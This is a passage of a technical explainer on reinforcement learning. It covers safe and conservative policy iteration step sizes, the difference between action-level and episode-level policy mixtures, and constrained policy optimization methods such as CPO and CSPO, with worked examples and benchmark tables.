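| | Original formula | Safe policy iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Gain rate G | 2 | 2 |
| Penalty P | 1,800 | 22.5 |
| Mixing constant α | 0.00056 | 0.044 |
| Guaranteed improvement | 0.00056 | 0.044 |

The last two rows are equal only because the guaranteed improvement is αG/2 and G is 2 in this example. The factor of 80 between the columns comes from the product DS. D can be at most 2 and S at most 2/(1−γ), which is 20 here, so DS can be at most 40. The original formula in effect uses 40, while the true product is 0.5. Safe policy iteration therefore never guarantees less than the original, and it guarantees the same only if the two policies differ completely and the advantages cover their whole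 possible range.

The formula also lets α grow as the agent approaches its target. For the delivery robot at the junction, 𝔸 is 0.0176, D is 0.18 and S is 0.176, so the first α is 0.062. As the robot comes closer to always taking the courtyard, 𝔸, D and S all shrink in the same proportion. Since D and S are both in the denominator, α rises. Each update therefore covers the same 6.2% of the original distance, and the robot reaches its target on the 17th update. The original α starts at 0.00005 and shrinks along with 𝔸, so the robot would need about 20,000 updates to get halfway and would never reach its target.

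Because D is in the denominator, the greedy policy is not always the best target. A policy with a slightly smaller advantage may allow a larger guaranteed improvement if it is closer to the current policy. Estimated greedy policies can also change from one update to the next, which keeps D large. *Safe Policy Iteration* suggests comparing the new greedy policy with the previous target and keeping whichever has the larger guaranteed improvement.

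S is hard to calculate in practice because it covers all states, including those the current policy never visits. In the earlier example where the agent loses 12 by taking the new action in s₁, the spread is 13, but an agent that has never been in s₁ cannot calculate this. The exact formula therefore suits problems where the action values are known.

### A separate constant for each state

A single α moves the policy towards the target everywhere, including in states where the target is worse. The second algorithm in *Safe Policy Iteration* gives each state its own constant α(s). Since the tighter bound is hard to maximise over so many constants, the algorithm uses a looser penalty:

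γqB²/(2(1−γ)²)

Here q is the largest action value under the current policy, and B is the largest total change in action probabilities in any one state. If D(s) is the distance between the two policies in state s, the total change in that state is α(s)D(s).

The penalty depends only on the state where the policy changes most, so once the policy changes by B in one state, it can change by up to B in every other state without increasing the penalty. The best choice is therefore α(s) = 0 wherever the target policy has no advantage over the current one, and α(s) = min(1, B/D(s)) elsewhere.

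The algorithm finds the best B by increasing it from zero. States where the two policies are similar reach α(s) = 1 early and then add nothing further to the gain. The algorithm sorts the states by D(s), follows the slope of the guaranteed improvement from each value of B at which a state reaches α(s) = 1 to the next, and stops where the slope is no longer positive.

Take three states with γ = 0.9 and q = 5:

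| State | Share of visits | Policy distance D(s) | Target's advantage | α(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.2 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2.0 | +1.0 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

The policy advantage is again 0.2, and the best budget is B = 0.026. State 1 gets a constant 20 times that of state 2 because its distance is shorter, so the same budget covers a larger part of it. The guaranteed improvement is 0.147, compared with 0.013 for a single constant calculated from D and S. In other cases a single constant can give the larger guarantee, because it has a tighter bound.

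The third algorithm, which the 2021 version added, has a separate constant for each state-action pair. In each state, it moves up to B/2 of probability from the actions with the lowest values to those with the highest, without taking any action's probability past its probability under the target policy. With only two actions, this is the same as using one constant per state, because one action gains whatever probability the other loses.

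*Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) extends separate constants to two-player games in which each player sees only part of the situation and one player's gain is the other's loss, with a separate step size for each stage of the game. Changes to a player's play at later stages could cancel its improvement at the first stage, so the proof makes the later steps small enough to preserve that improvement. The proof relies on continuity, so it shows that suitable step sizes exist but gives no formula for them.

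### Allowing for sampling error

When the agent estimates the policy advantage from samples, the estimate Â may be too high. Suppose it is off by at most u. The sampled version of safe policy iteration subtracts u from the estimate before calculating the step:

α = (1−γ)²(Â − u)/(γD_max²)

The agent stops when Â is below u, because the true advantage might then be negative. Kakade and Langford's algorithm leaves a similar margin.

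This formula loses much of what the exact version gained. It replaces the average policy distance D with D_max, the largest distance in any state. Estimating the advantage spread accurately would take too many samples, so the formula uses an upper limit for it as well. Since no action value can exceed 1/(1−γ), the spread is at most D_max/(1−γ), which is why D_max appears squared. If the target and current policies disagree completely in even one state, D_max is 2 and, without sampling error, the formula is the same as the original one. With Â = 0.2, u = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, α is 0.0003 if D_max is 2 and 0.004 if D_max is 0.5.

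The target's behaviour in states without data therefore matters. When several targets look equally good, the algorithm picks the one closest to the current policy, so the target keeps the old behaviour in states the agent did not visit. This rule would have protected the two-state agent by keeping its old action in s₁ and changing only its action in s₀.

To measure the advantage of a given target to within u with probability at least 1−δ, the agent needs

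N = 16 ln(2/δ) / (9(1−γ)²u²)

trajectories. For γ = 0.9, u = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, that is about 53,000 trajectories of 68 steps each, or 3.6 million steps for one update. Halving u takes four times as many trajectories. In the example with Â = 0.2, it would increase α by only half. If the guarantee is to hold over many updates, the agent must also divide δ among them, though this adds little because N depends only on the logarithm of δ.

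Choosing a mixing constant for each state requires far more data, because the agent must measure the target's advantage in every state separately. It runs a batch of trajectories for each state-action pair, so the amount of data grows with the number of pairs.

### Experiments with full, conservative and safe updates

*Safe Policy Iteration* compares the methods on three small problems. In one, the chain walk, an agent moves left or right along a row of states. Each move goes the wrong way with probability 0.1, and the agent earns 1 whenever it enters one of two states a quarter of the way from either end. With 50 states, γ = 0.9 and exact values, full updates reached the optimal policy in one step. Safe policy iteration took 44 updates with a single constant and more than 100 with a constant per state, which relies on a looser bound. A single constant with that looser bound took almost 300,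 so in this test the tighter bound helped more than a separate constant for each state. The original step size was much slower still and can reach the optimum only in the limit.

The ranking changed with sampled values. The results below are averaged over ten runs on a four-state chain with γ = 0.5 and u = 0.1. The last column is the number of updates multiplied by the number of transitions per update.

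| Method | Updates until stopping | Final return | Transitions per update | Total transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original step size | 262 | 1.593 | 1.9 million | 507 million |
| Safe, single constant | 16.5 | 1.601 | 1.9 million | 32 million |
| Safe, constant per state | 15 | 1.800 | 13.3 million | 199 million |

Only the version with a constant per state reached the optimal return of 1.8. To guarantee against harmful updates, the other two stopped when the estimated advantage fell below the error margin, which left them short of the optimum. A larger margin made the shortfall worse. With γ = 0.65 and u of about 0.36, they stopped at returns of 1.47 and 1.49, less than 60% of the optimal 2.57.

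Another test on the four-state chain used a known difficult case, in which a simple formula can only approximate the action values. Full updates oscillated between two poor policies. Both safe versions reached the optimal policy, while updates with the original step size moved towards it slowly.

The prison is a grid of five by five cells with a trap in the centre and walls that end the episode at a loss, so the agent does best to avoid both. Its moves often don't take it where it intended. With exact values, a single constant was again the fastest of the cautious methods. With sampled values, full updates kept switching between the optimal policy and worse ones. The original step size and the single constant improved the policy slowly, with the single constant slightly ahead. A separate constant for each state did better, and one for each state-action pair did best, reaching the optimum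 with little fluctuation.

These rankings are based on the number of updates, which favours the more flexible versions. In the prison task, those versions used about 260,000 transitions per update, compared with 10,000 for the others. All the methods also ran with far fewer samples than the theory requires, so the guarantee of improvement did not apply.

The Blackjack test limited the agent to three target policies, none of them good in all situations. The game had 260 states and three actions (take a card, stop, or double the stake). With full updates, the agent cycled among the three policies. With either the original step size or the single constant, it settled on a mixture of them. Separate constants let the agent follow different policies in different states. It learned faster and reached better policies that no such mixture can represent. Matching this flexibility with a single constant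 would require about 10⁷³ target policies. The experiment used γ = 0.8 because the penalty would otherwise have made the steps too small.

### Fixed constants

The simplest alternative is to choose one α in advance and keep it. Scherrer describes a variant that also trains every target on the same distribution of states, which is easier to program because the agent does not have to collect states from its latest policy.

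Fixed constants did well in the experiments. On the difficult four-state chain, α = 0.5 reached the optimum very quickly and without oscillation. In the prison, α = 0.05 soon reached a good policy, though with some instability and a slightly lower final return than the best safe version. But the experimenters chose the value for the chain by trying 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. This is easy in a simulator, but each bad value means running a worse policy, which may be unacceptable on a real machine. A good value for one problem can also be harmful in another. For the two-state agent, α = 0.5 would lower the return from 1 to −1.5.

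### Steps that shrink on a schedule

Another option is to shrink α in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of updates so far. The justification comes from a general method that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956 for finding the highest point of a smooth function over a set that contains all mixtures of its members. In each round, the method replaces the function with its tangent at the current point, finds the member of the set where the tangent is highest, and moves part of the way there.

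Conservative policy iteration does the same, where the set is the policies and the function is the return. The slope of the tangent towards a target policy is G, so the tangent is highest at the target with the largest policy advantage. The mixing constant α is the step size. Agarwal and colleagues pointed out this connection in *Variance-Reduced Conservative Policy Iteration*, and Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025) used it to derive a faster rate in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*.

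Their analysis needs a condition called variational gradient dominance. It states that the current policy's shortfall Δ, compared with the best policy in the class the agent can choose from, is at most νG for the best available target, plus a fixed remainder. In other words, a policy that no target can improve much must already be nearly the best. Leaving out the remainder and the estimation errors, the general bound becomes

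Δ_{k+1} ≤ Δ_k − αΔ_k/ν + Pα²

With α = 2ν/(k+2), the last term is 4ν²P/(k+2)², and induction shows that Δ_k stays below 4ν²P/(k+1). Reducing the shortfall to ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε updates. Sherman and colleagues contrast this with the 1/ε² updates in the classical analysis, where every step maximises the guaranteed improvement.

This difference is due more to the condition than to the schedule. Under the same condition, a step that maximises the bound reduces the shortfall Δ by at least Δ²/(4ν²P). Each update therefore raises 1/Δ by at least 1/(4ν²P), so after k updates Δ is at most 4ν²P/k, which is practically the same result. *Safe Policy Iteration* gives a proof of this kind for exact values that covers both its own steps and the original ones, assuming that every policy visits every state with some minimum probability. The older figure of 1/ε² does not require this assumption,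 and it refers to the number of updates until the policy advantage is small.

The constants in the bound remain large. For γ = 0.9 and ν = 1, the full theorem limits the shortfall after K updates to 24,000/K plus error terms. Leaving those terms aside, the bound reaches 0.1 after 240,000 updates. Sherman and colleagues estimated ν in four simple control tasks and video games. It stayed moderate and fell to about 1 or below as learning converged. They measured it while training with a different algorithm and took the best return of each run as the attainable optimum.

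With a schedule, the agent need not calculate a new α from each estimated advantage, although someone has to supply ν. But individual updates can make the policy worse. With ν = 1, the first three steps are 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5, and the first would reduce the two-state agent's return from 1 to −3.7. The theorem guarantees a good final policy but not improvement at every update, so a schedule suits training in simulation better than learning on a machine in use.

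### Reusing samples between updates

Conservative policy iteration discards each batch of samples after one update because the policy has changed, which is partly why it needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples. When α is small, however, the policy changes very little, so the old measurements are still nearly correct.

The variance-reduced version by Agarwal and colleagues uses this. It keeps all earlier measurements but multiplies their weight by a factor below 1 at each update, then adds a new measurement and a correction for the change in policy since the last update. To estimate the correction, the agent follows a random mixture of its last two policies, takes a random action at one random moment and another at a later one, and records a reward from the rest of the episode. This shows how changing the policy in one state affects the value of changing it in another. The algorithm needs three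 episodes per update instead of a large batch and uses a fixed α.

A total on the order of 1/ε³ means a million samples at ε = 0.01 instead of a hundred million, ignoring constants that depend on γ and the number of actions. If every policy the agent might use visits the states that an optimal policy visits, the total is on the order of 1/ε², compared with 1/ε³ for the original algorithm under the same assumption.

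### When a full update is right

With exact action values, a full update never makes the policy worse, so a partial update has no advantage. A full update multiplies the largest shortfall from the optimal value in any state by at most γ. A partial update with mixing constant α achieves a fraction α of that reduction, so it multiplies the shortfall by at most 1−α(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, reducing the shortfall to a tenth takes at most 22 full updates, or at most 114 partial updates with α = 0.2.

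The formulas that maximise a lower bound use the average advantage and the penalty, but do not account for the target being better everywhere. This is why safe policy iteration took 44 updates on a chain that exact policy iteration solved in one. The formulas give α = 1 only when (1−γ)𝔸 is at least γDS, which happens when the target is already close to the current policy. A designer who has exact values should therefore use α = 1 from the start instead of these formulas.

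## Mixing single actions and mixing whole episodes

In the action-level mixtures used so far, the agent picks one of the two policies at random at every step. It can instead pick once, at the start of an episode, and follow that policy to the end, which gives an episode-level mixture.

The names for these kinds of mixing vary between papers. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, call the two kinds step mixtures and episodic mixtures. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Policies*, use "action-mixture" for a third method, in which an agent combines the outputs of several models into one action. The kind of mixing matters because two policies that are safe on their own can be dangerous under one kind and harmless under another.

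### Passing a pillar on either side

Suppose the delivery robot has to get round a pillar in two moves. It passes safely if both moves go to the same side, but if it makes one move to each side, it hits the pillar and receives a penalty of 1. The current policy always goes left and the target policy always goes right, so neither ever crashes.

Under an action-level mixture, the robot goes left twice with probability (1−α)² and right twice with probability α². Otherwise it crashes, with probability 2α(1−α), which is 18% at α = 0.1. The crash probability peaks at 50% for α = 0.5 and falls back to zero for the full update, so every partial update in this example is less safe than the full one. Longer manoeuvres are riskier, and if five moves had to match, the robot would crash 41% of the time at α = 0.1.

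Under an episode-level mixture with α = 0.1, the robot passes on the left in 90% of episodes and on the right in 10%, and it never crashes. Combining the two policies' outputs is the most dangerous option, because if one policy steers 30 degrees left and the other 30 degrees right, their equally weighted average steers straight at the pillar every time.

A lemma in *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) helps explain the crashes. Any policy that randomises at each step visits states and actions exactly as often as some episode-level mixture of deterministic policies. For the robot's action-level mixture, those deterministic policies include "left, then right" and "right, then left", which neither original policy follows and which have a combined probability of 18% at α = 0.1.

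The robot can detect the danger before it updates. An action's cost advantage is the extra expected cost of taking that action once and then returning to the current policy. If the robot goes right on its first move and then follows its current policy, it goes left and crashes, so the cost advantage is 1. Going right on the second move, after a left, also has a cost advantage of 1. Along the current policy's path these add up to 2, so for small α the expected cost rises by about 2α (exactly 2α − 2α²). With a cost limit of 0.05, the robot would have to keep α below about 0.026.

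The same calculation can also keep the robot from a better route. Even if the right side were quicker, each single move to the right would lead to a crash, so no small step away from "always left" would look worthwhile. *Convex-Concave Reinforcement Learning* (Deshmukh, Chittepu and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to the policy advantage, which changes only one decision at a time, whereas the true return depends on products of the probabilities of consecutive decisions. Deshmukh, Chittepu and colleagues therefore optimise over a window of k consecutive decisions, where k = 1 gives the policy advantage and a window as long as the episode gives the exact change in return. Their method learned faster than standard ones on test problems with delayed rewards, and its lead over one widely used method grew with the number of decisions that had to be coordinated. On four standard control tasks,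 longer windows mostly added noise.

### Why episode-level mixtures average exactly

A trajectory τ is the whole sequence of states and actions in an episode. Under an episode-level mixture, the agent produces τ either by drawing the current policy and then following it, or by drawing the target and following that. The probability of τ is therefore

P(τ) = (1−α) P(τ|π) + α P(τ|π')

Multiplying both sides by the discounted sum of rewards along τ and adding up over all trajectories gives

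J(mixture) = (1−α) J(π) + α J(π')

With costs in place of rewards, the same steps give

J_C(mixture) = (1−α) J_C(π) + α J_C(π')

The state distribution is also a weighted average, as Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) note in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*. None of this requires α to be small or the two policies to be similar.

For an action-level mixture, the probability of τ contains a product with a factor (1−α)π + απ' for each step. Expanding the product gives a term for every possible sequence of switches between the policies, so the mixture's expected cost is generally not the weighted average of the two policies' expected costs. Li and colleagues prove that it is the weighted average if the policies differ at only one step of the episode. The robot at the junction makes only one choice, so its expected cost at α = 0.2 is the weighted average of 0.027 and 0.27, which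 is 0.076.

The average applies before the agent draws a policy. At α = 0.3, the junction robot has an expected cost of 0.1, exactly its limit. But in 30% of episodes it draws the target policy and follows it for the whole episode, with an expected cost of 0.27. Li and colleagues similarly note that the policy the agent draws for an episode may fall below the required minimum return, even though the mixture as a whole does not.

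Exact averaging also removes the benefit that made small steps attractive. A weighted average of two returns can't exceed the larger one, so an episode-level mixture improves on the current policy only if the target policy has a higher return. At α = 1/24, the two-state agent would earn 0.54 under the episode-level mixture, compared with 1.02 under the action-level mixture, because it could no longer follow the target in s₀ and then return to the old policy in s₁.

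### A single policy with the same visits

An episode-level mixture requires the agent to remember which policy it drew. But there is also a policy without memory that visits every state and takes every action there equally often. It mixes the two policies afresh at each step, with a weight that depends on the state:

π_eq(a|s) = (1−w(s)) π(a|s) + w(s) π'(a|s)

w(s) = α d^π'(s) / [ (1−α) d^π(s) + α d^π'(s) ]

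The weight w(s) is the share of the mixture's visits to s that come from the target policy. Both policies visit the starting state equally often, so w is α there and the robot at the pillar goes right with probability α. After a move to the left, w is 0 because only "always left" reaches that state, so the robot goes left again; likewise, w is 1 after a move to the right, and it goes right again.

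Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove a general version, which covers any policy whose actions depend on the history of the episode. For finite problems with γ below 1, the argument is short. Let d(s,a) be the discounted share of time that an agent spends taking action a in state s. For every policy,

Σ_a d(s',a) = (1−γ) Pr(s₀ = s') + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s'|s,a) d(s,a)

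This equation is linear, so if the visits of π and π' satisfy it, their weighted average does too. In each state, π_eq takes the actions in the same proportions as in that average. With these proportions fixed, the equation has only one solution, so the visits of π_eq equal the weighted average.

π_eq therefore has the same expected return and cost as the episode-level mixture, but individual episodes can differ, as Laroche and colleagues stress. Suppose the robot has to pass ten pillars in a row, with α = 0.1. Under the episode-level mixture, it passes all ten on the left in 90% of episodes. Under π_eq, it does so in only 35%, because it chooses a side separately at each pillar. One policy could therefore satisfy a limit on the probability of a very costly episode while the other violates it.

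The weights w(s) are hard to compute because they depend on how often each policy visits each state, and the agent may never have run the target policy. Even in a game with known rules, the exact update must go through every state, which takes a lot of computation in large games, as *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (2024) points out.

One way round this is to run the episode-level mixture, record the states and actions, and train a network to imitate the record. The proportion of visits to s in which the agent took action a estimates π_eq(a|s), provided that later steps are given less weight, as in the discounted distribution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) uses this kind of imitation to give a game-playing agent an average of its past strategies. Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Deep Reinforcement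 Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Games*, apply it to games with very large populations. Their method produces one network instead of a growing collection, although the stored data still grow with every round of training. The agent must also run the target policy to collect the data, so it can't use this method to check in advance whether the target is safe.

### The tightrope

The two-state agent needed small steps because its values were wrong. *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) shows that small steps can do harm even when the values are exact, if the target policy comes from planning several moves ahead.

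In their example, an agent stands in front of a tightrope. It can stay where it is and earn nothing, or step up to the rope. At the rope, the confident action takes it across, where it earns 1 at every later step. The hesitant action makes it fall, after which it loses c at every later step. The current policy is hesitant everywhere, so the agent stays where it is and earns 0. A planner that looks at least two moves ahead finds the confident policy, which is optimal.

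An action-level mixture of the two sometimes steps up to the rope and then hesitates. Its return is negative whenever c is greater than α/(1−α). The returns for γ = 0.9 and c = 1 are as follows. (As in the two-state example, rescaling the rewards to the usual range would not change the comparison.)

| α | Action-level mixture | Episode-level mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −0.73 | 0.08 |
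| 0.1 | −3.41 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | −3.47 | 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4.05 |
| 0.8 | 4.74 | 6.48 |
| 1 | 8.10 | 8.10 |

Every action-level step with α below 0.5 performs worse than leaving the policy unchanged. The episode-level mixture improves on the current policy at every α because the target policy is better over a full episode and the agent follows whichever policy it starts with until the episode ends.

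Efroni and colleagues also determine when such failures are possible. If the planner looks a fixed number of moves ahead, and that number is at least two, only the full update is certain to improve the policy in every decision problem. They also study a planner with a parameter κ between 0 and 1. It plans as if the agent will carry on with the new plan with probability κ after each move, and otherwise go back to the current policy for good. A partial update towards this planner's policy improves the value in every problem if and only if α is at least κ. (Here "improves" means that no state's value falls and at least one rises, unless the policy is already optimal.)

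One way to understand the condition is that a mixture with α below κ departs from the plan more often than the planning step assumes. When κ = 0, planning extends only one move ahead, as in ordinary policy iteration, and any α above 0 improves the policy if the values are exact.

As with the pillar, the policy advantage shows the problem. The hesitant agent visits only the place in front of the rope, where stepping up and then hesitating is worth −8.1, so conservative policy iteration would reject the confident policy as a target. Efroni and colleagues build a similar check into their algorithm. In each state, it moves towards the planner's action only if taking that action and then following the current policy is at least as good as the current policy's average. Otherwise it uses the best action found by looking one move ahead.

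### Averaging the parameters of two networks

Averaging the parameters of two neural network policies, with weights 1−α and α, produces neither an action-level nor an episode-level mixture, because a network's action probabilities are not a linear function of its parameters.

Averaging two networks' parameters can give a different policy from mixing their action probabilities, even for the simplest networks. Suppose each network has a single parameter, a score for going right, which a logistic function turns into a probability. If the first network goes right with probability 0.01 and the second with probability 0.99, an action-level mixture with weight α = 0.1 on the second goes right with probability 0.108. Averaging the scores with the same weights gives a probability of about 0.025.

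With more layers, averaging the parameters can produce a network that behaves like neither original. Suppose the score is the product of two parameters, which are 3 and −3 in one network and −3 and 3 in the other. Both scores are −9, so both networks go left almost every time, and so would any mixture of the two policies. But averaging the parameters with equal weights gives 0 and 0, and thus a score of 0. The averaged network chooses each side with probability one half and hits the pillar in half of all episodes.

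The agent can run a true mixture by keeping both networks and either sampling one of them or averaging their output probabilities in the current state. Laurière and colleagues note that there is no easy and efficient way to sum or average the networks themselves. Later experiments show that averaged weights can still work well, but the guarantees for mixtures do not apply to them.

### When each kind of mixture fits

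Action-level mixing suits an agent that improves one policy over many updates. The new policy does not have to remember which policy was drawn, and it can benefit from a target that is good in some states and bad in others. Action-level mixing also works for a machine that runs continuously, without natural episodes. It is risky when several actions depend on one another, so the agent should check the cost advantage as well as the reward advantage before each update.

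Episode-level mixing suits an agent that must keep to a cost limit and knows the expected cost of both policies, because it can then calculate the expected cost of any mixture exactly. Episode-level mixing also uses the target policy in fewer episodes. With α = 0.01 and episodes of 100 steps, it uses the target policy in 1% of episodes, while action-level mixing uses it at least once in 63%.

Mixing whole episodes is useful when each episode is a separate customer or patient. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* that a randomised experiment on a population of users is such a mixture. They propose giving a share α of episodes to an exploring policy and the rest to a cautious one, which lowers the average return by an amount at most proportional to α. Algorithms that mix in a safe baseline policy use both kinds of mixture.

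## Keeping within a cost limit during training

During training, an agent usually cannot calculate a mixture's expected cost in advance because it has not yet run the target policy. But it can measure the target's cost advantage in the states it currently visits, just as it measures the policy advantage. We can then bound how much a partial update can raise the cost, using the same argument we use to bound how much it can lower the return.

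### The cost bound for a partial update

The performance difference lemma works for costs as well as for rewards. From it, Achiam and colleagues derive an upper bound on the change in expected cost between any two policies:

J_C(π_new) − J_C(π) ≤ (1/(1−γ)) E[ Σ_a π_new(a|s) A_C(s,a) ] + (2γM/(1−γ)²) E[ D_TV(π_new, π)[s] ]

Both expectations are over the states that the current policy visits. A_C is the cost advantage, and M is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The first term is the change in cost if the agent kept visiting the same states. The second term allows for the other states it may reach.

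The version for an action-level mixture follows by substitution. Let 𝔸_C be the target's cost advantage averaged over the visited states, m_C the largest absolute value of its average cost advantage in any state, and T its average total variation distance from the current policy. For the mixture, these three quantities become α𝔸_C, αm_C and αT, so

cost increase ≤ G_C α + P_C α²

with G_C = 𝔸_C/(1−γ) and P_C = 2γm_C T/(1−γ)².

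The bound for the return has the same form as the cost bound, except that its linear term is a gain. If the target is riskier than the current policy, the linear term in the cost bound is an increase in cost. A small α can then keep this increase within the slack, but cannot prevent it.

### The largest α that fits the slack

Setting the bound equal to the slack and solving for α gives

α_max = [ √(G_C² + 4P_C × slack) − G_C ] / (2P_C)

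The target policy for which safe policy iteration chose α = 0.044 with γ = 0.9 had a policy distance D of 0.5, so T = D/2 = 0.25. If its average cost advantage is 0.05 and its largest cost advantage is 1, then G_C is 0.5 and P_C is 45. The agent should use the smaller of the α that maximises the guaranteed improvement and the α that fits the slack.

| Slack | Largest α within the slack | α used | Guaranteed improvement in return |
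|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.144 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.044 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With plenty of slack, the quadratic term dominates and α_max is roughly the square root of slack/P_C, so cutting the slack to a tenth still allows about a third of the step. With very little slack, the linear term dominates and α_max falls in proportion to the slack. At zero slack, the agent can take a step only if the target lowers the cost. If G_C were −0.5, for example, it could use an α of up to 0.011.

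The bound is conservative. The delivery robot at the junction has a slack of 0.073, for which the formula allows an α of 0.11, but the robot's cost would not reach the limit until α = 0.30.

The agent can measure 𝔸_C and T but not m_C, just as it can't measure m in the bound for the return. In the two-state example, where the harm happens in a fraction α² of episodes, the measured 𝔸_C would be zero and only m_C would reflect the harm. If costs are between 0 and 1, the largest possible value of m_C is 1/(1−γ). Using this value in the example above raises P_C to 450 and lowers the largest α for a slack of 0.1 from 0.042 to 0.014.

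### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimization (CPO) for neural networks, where an update changes the network's parameters instead of mixing two policies. They first derived an update that respects the full bound. If the first policy is within the cost limit, this update never lowers the return or exceeds the limit. But when γ is close to 1, the penalties are so large that the steps may become very small.

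CPO therefore drops the second term of the bound and restricts the size of the step instead. Each update looks for the policy with the highest average advantage over the visited states, subject to two conditions:

J_C(π) + (1/(1−γ)) E[ Σ_a π_new(a|s) A_C(s,a) ] ≤ limit

average KL divergence from the current policy ≤ δ

For a mixture, the first condition would be G_C α ≤ slack. With G_C = 0.5 and a slack of 0.1, this condition allows α up to 0.2. At α = 0.2, the full bound permits the cost to rise by 1.9, which is 19 times the slack. Only the trust region, of size δ, guards against such a rise.

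Its protection is weak in theory. The expected cost after an update can exceed the limit by as much as

√(2δ) γM/(1−γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this expression is about 1,400 times M. If the cost is at most 1 per step, no policy can have an expected cost above 100, so the guarantee is uninformative unless M is below about 0.07. To keep the excess below 1 with M = 0.1, δ would have to be about 0.0000005, which is 20,000 times smaller. The same expression, with M computed from reward advantages, limits how much a CPO update can lower the return.

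In practice, CPO replaces the reward and the cost with linear approximations and the KL divergence with a quadratic one, which makes the best step quick to compute. It then shortens the step until estimates from the current batch satisfy both the cost limit and the KL limit. If no policy in the trust region appears to meet the cost limit, CPO uses the update only to lower the cost. Most of the experiments also added a safety margin to the cost, equal to a second network's predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps.

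The tests covered two simulated tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running around a wide circle but has to stay within a strip narrower than the circle. In Gather, it collects apples and has to avoid bombs. A point mass and a four-legged robot learned both tasks, and a simple humanoid learned Circle. The main baseline was a primal-dual method, which multiplies the cost by a coefficient and subtracts the result from the reward. The coefficient rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.

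CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit in every task and held it there, with no loss of return compared with the primal-dual method. This is much better than its guarantee, which allows an excess of 5,600 times M at the γ of 0.995 used here. The primal-dual method usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during training, for example when the four-legged robot learned to run after about 350 updates. Without the cost constraint, the same trust-region method ended well over the limit. Fixed penalties were hard to set. With a weight of 1, the four-legged robot in Circle ran up huge costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. For most tasks, these costs include the safety margin. Without the margin, CPO still came close to meeting the limit.

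### Projection and faster correction

CPO handles reward and safety in a single step. Projection-based constrained policy optimization (PCPO, 2020) takes the best step for reward first, then moves to the nearest policy that appears to meet the cost limit. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *CUP*, object that both methods rely on linear and quadratic approximations whose errors nobody has bounded, and that both need heavy computation with a very large matrix. Their conservative update policy (CUP) keeps PCPO's two stages but uses ordinary gradient steps in each. It also has a tighter bound on the cost, which covers the averaged advantage estimates used in practice.

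In primal-dual methods, the multiplier starts to rise only after the cost has gone over the limit, so the policy stays over until the multiplier catches up. By then the multiplier may be too large, which makes the policy too cautious. Constraint-sensitive policy optimization (*CSPO*; Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds an immediate correction. If the expected cost is g over the limit and changes at a rate n as the parameters move in the steepest direction, the shortest way back has length g/n. CSPO moves the parameters a fixed fraction of that length, with the aim of removing the same fraction of the excess. For the same excess, the correction is therefore shorter where the cost changes faster. Within the limit the correction is zero, so it does not change which policy is best.

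Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot problems. In five tasks, robots earn reward for running and incur a cost for going too fast. In the other four, a point robot or a car must reach goals or buttons while avoiding unsafe areas. The cost limit was 25, and each method had five training runs of 10 million steps. The table gives average returns near the end of training, with average costs in brackets, for five of the nine tasks. PPO-Lag is a widely used primal-dual method.

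| Task | CPO | PPO-Lag | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (running) | 3,056 (19.6) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,232 (24.5) |
| Humanoid (running) | 6,213 (18.3) | 6,415 (25.5) | 6,497 (18.0) |
| Hopper (running) | 1,639 (28.1) | 607 (22.6) | 1,692 (7.1) |
| PointGoal (navigation) | 22.6 (26.9) | 21.8 (22.0) | 23.8 (23.7) |
| CarGoal (navigation) | 26.7 (27.4) | 27.7 (26.8) | 27.1 (24.0) |

CSPO finished within the limit in all nine tasks. CPO exceeded it in Hopper and in three of the navigation tasks, so its good results in Circle and Gather do not hold for every task. PCPO tended to be too cautious. In Ant, its return was only 1,729 at a cost of 18.5, but in PointGoal its cost was 27.1, which is over the limit. CSPO did not always have the best return. In HalfCheetah, another running task, its return was 2,008, while FOCOPS, a first-order relative of CPO, reached 2,871 and also stayed within the limit.

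These figures are from the end of training, and violations may have been worse earlier. Belouadah and colleagues also counted violations during training and measured how many epochs of 20,000 steps it took to get back within the limit.

| Task | CUP | PPO-Lag | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal: violations | 98 | 112 | 66 |
| PointGoal: epochs to recover | 9.3 | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| Ant: violations | 125 | 122 | 123 |
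| Ant: epochs to recover | 21.4 | 14.0 | 5.2 |
| Humanoid: violations | 36 | 140 | 101 |
| Humanoid: epochs to recover | 6.3 | 9.7 | 4.9 |

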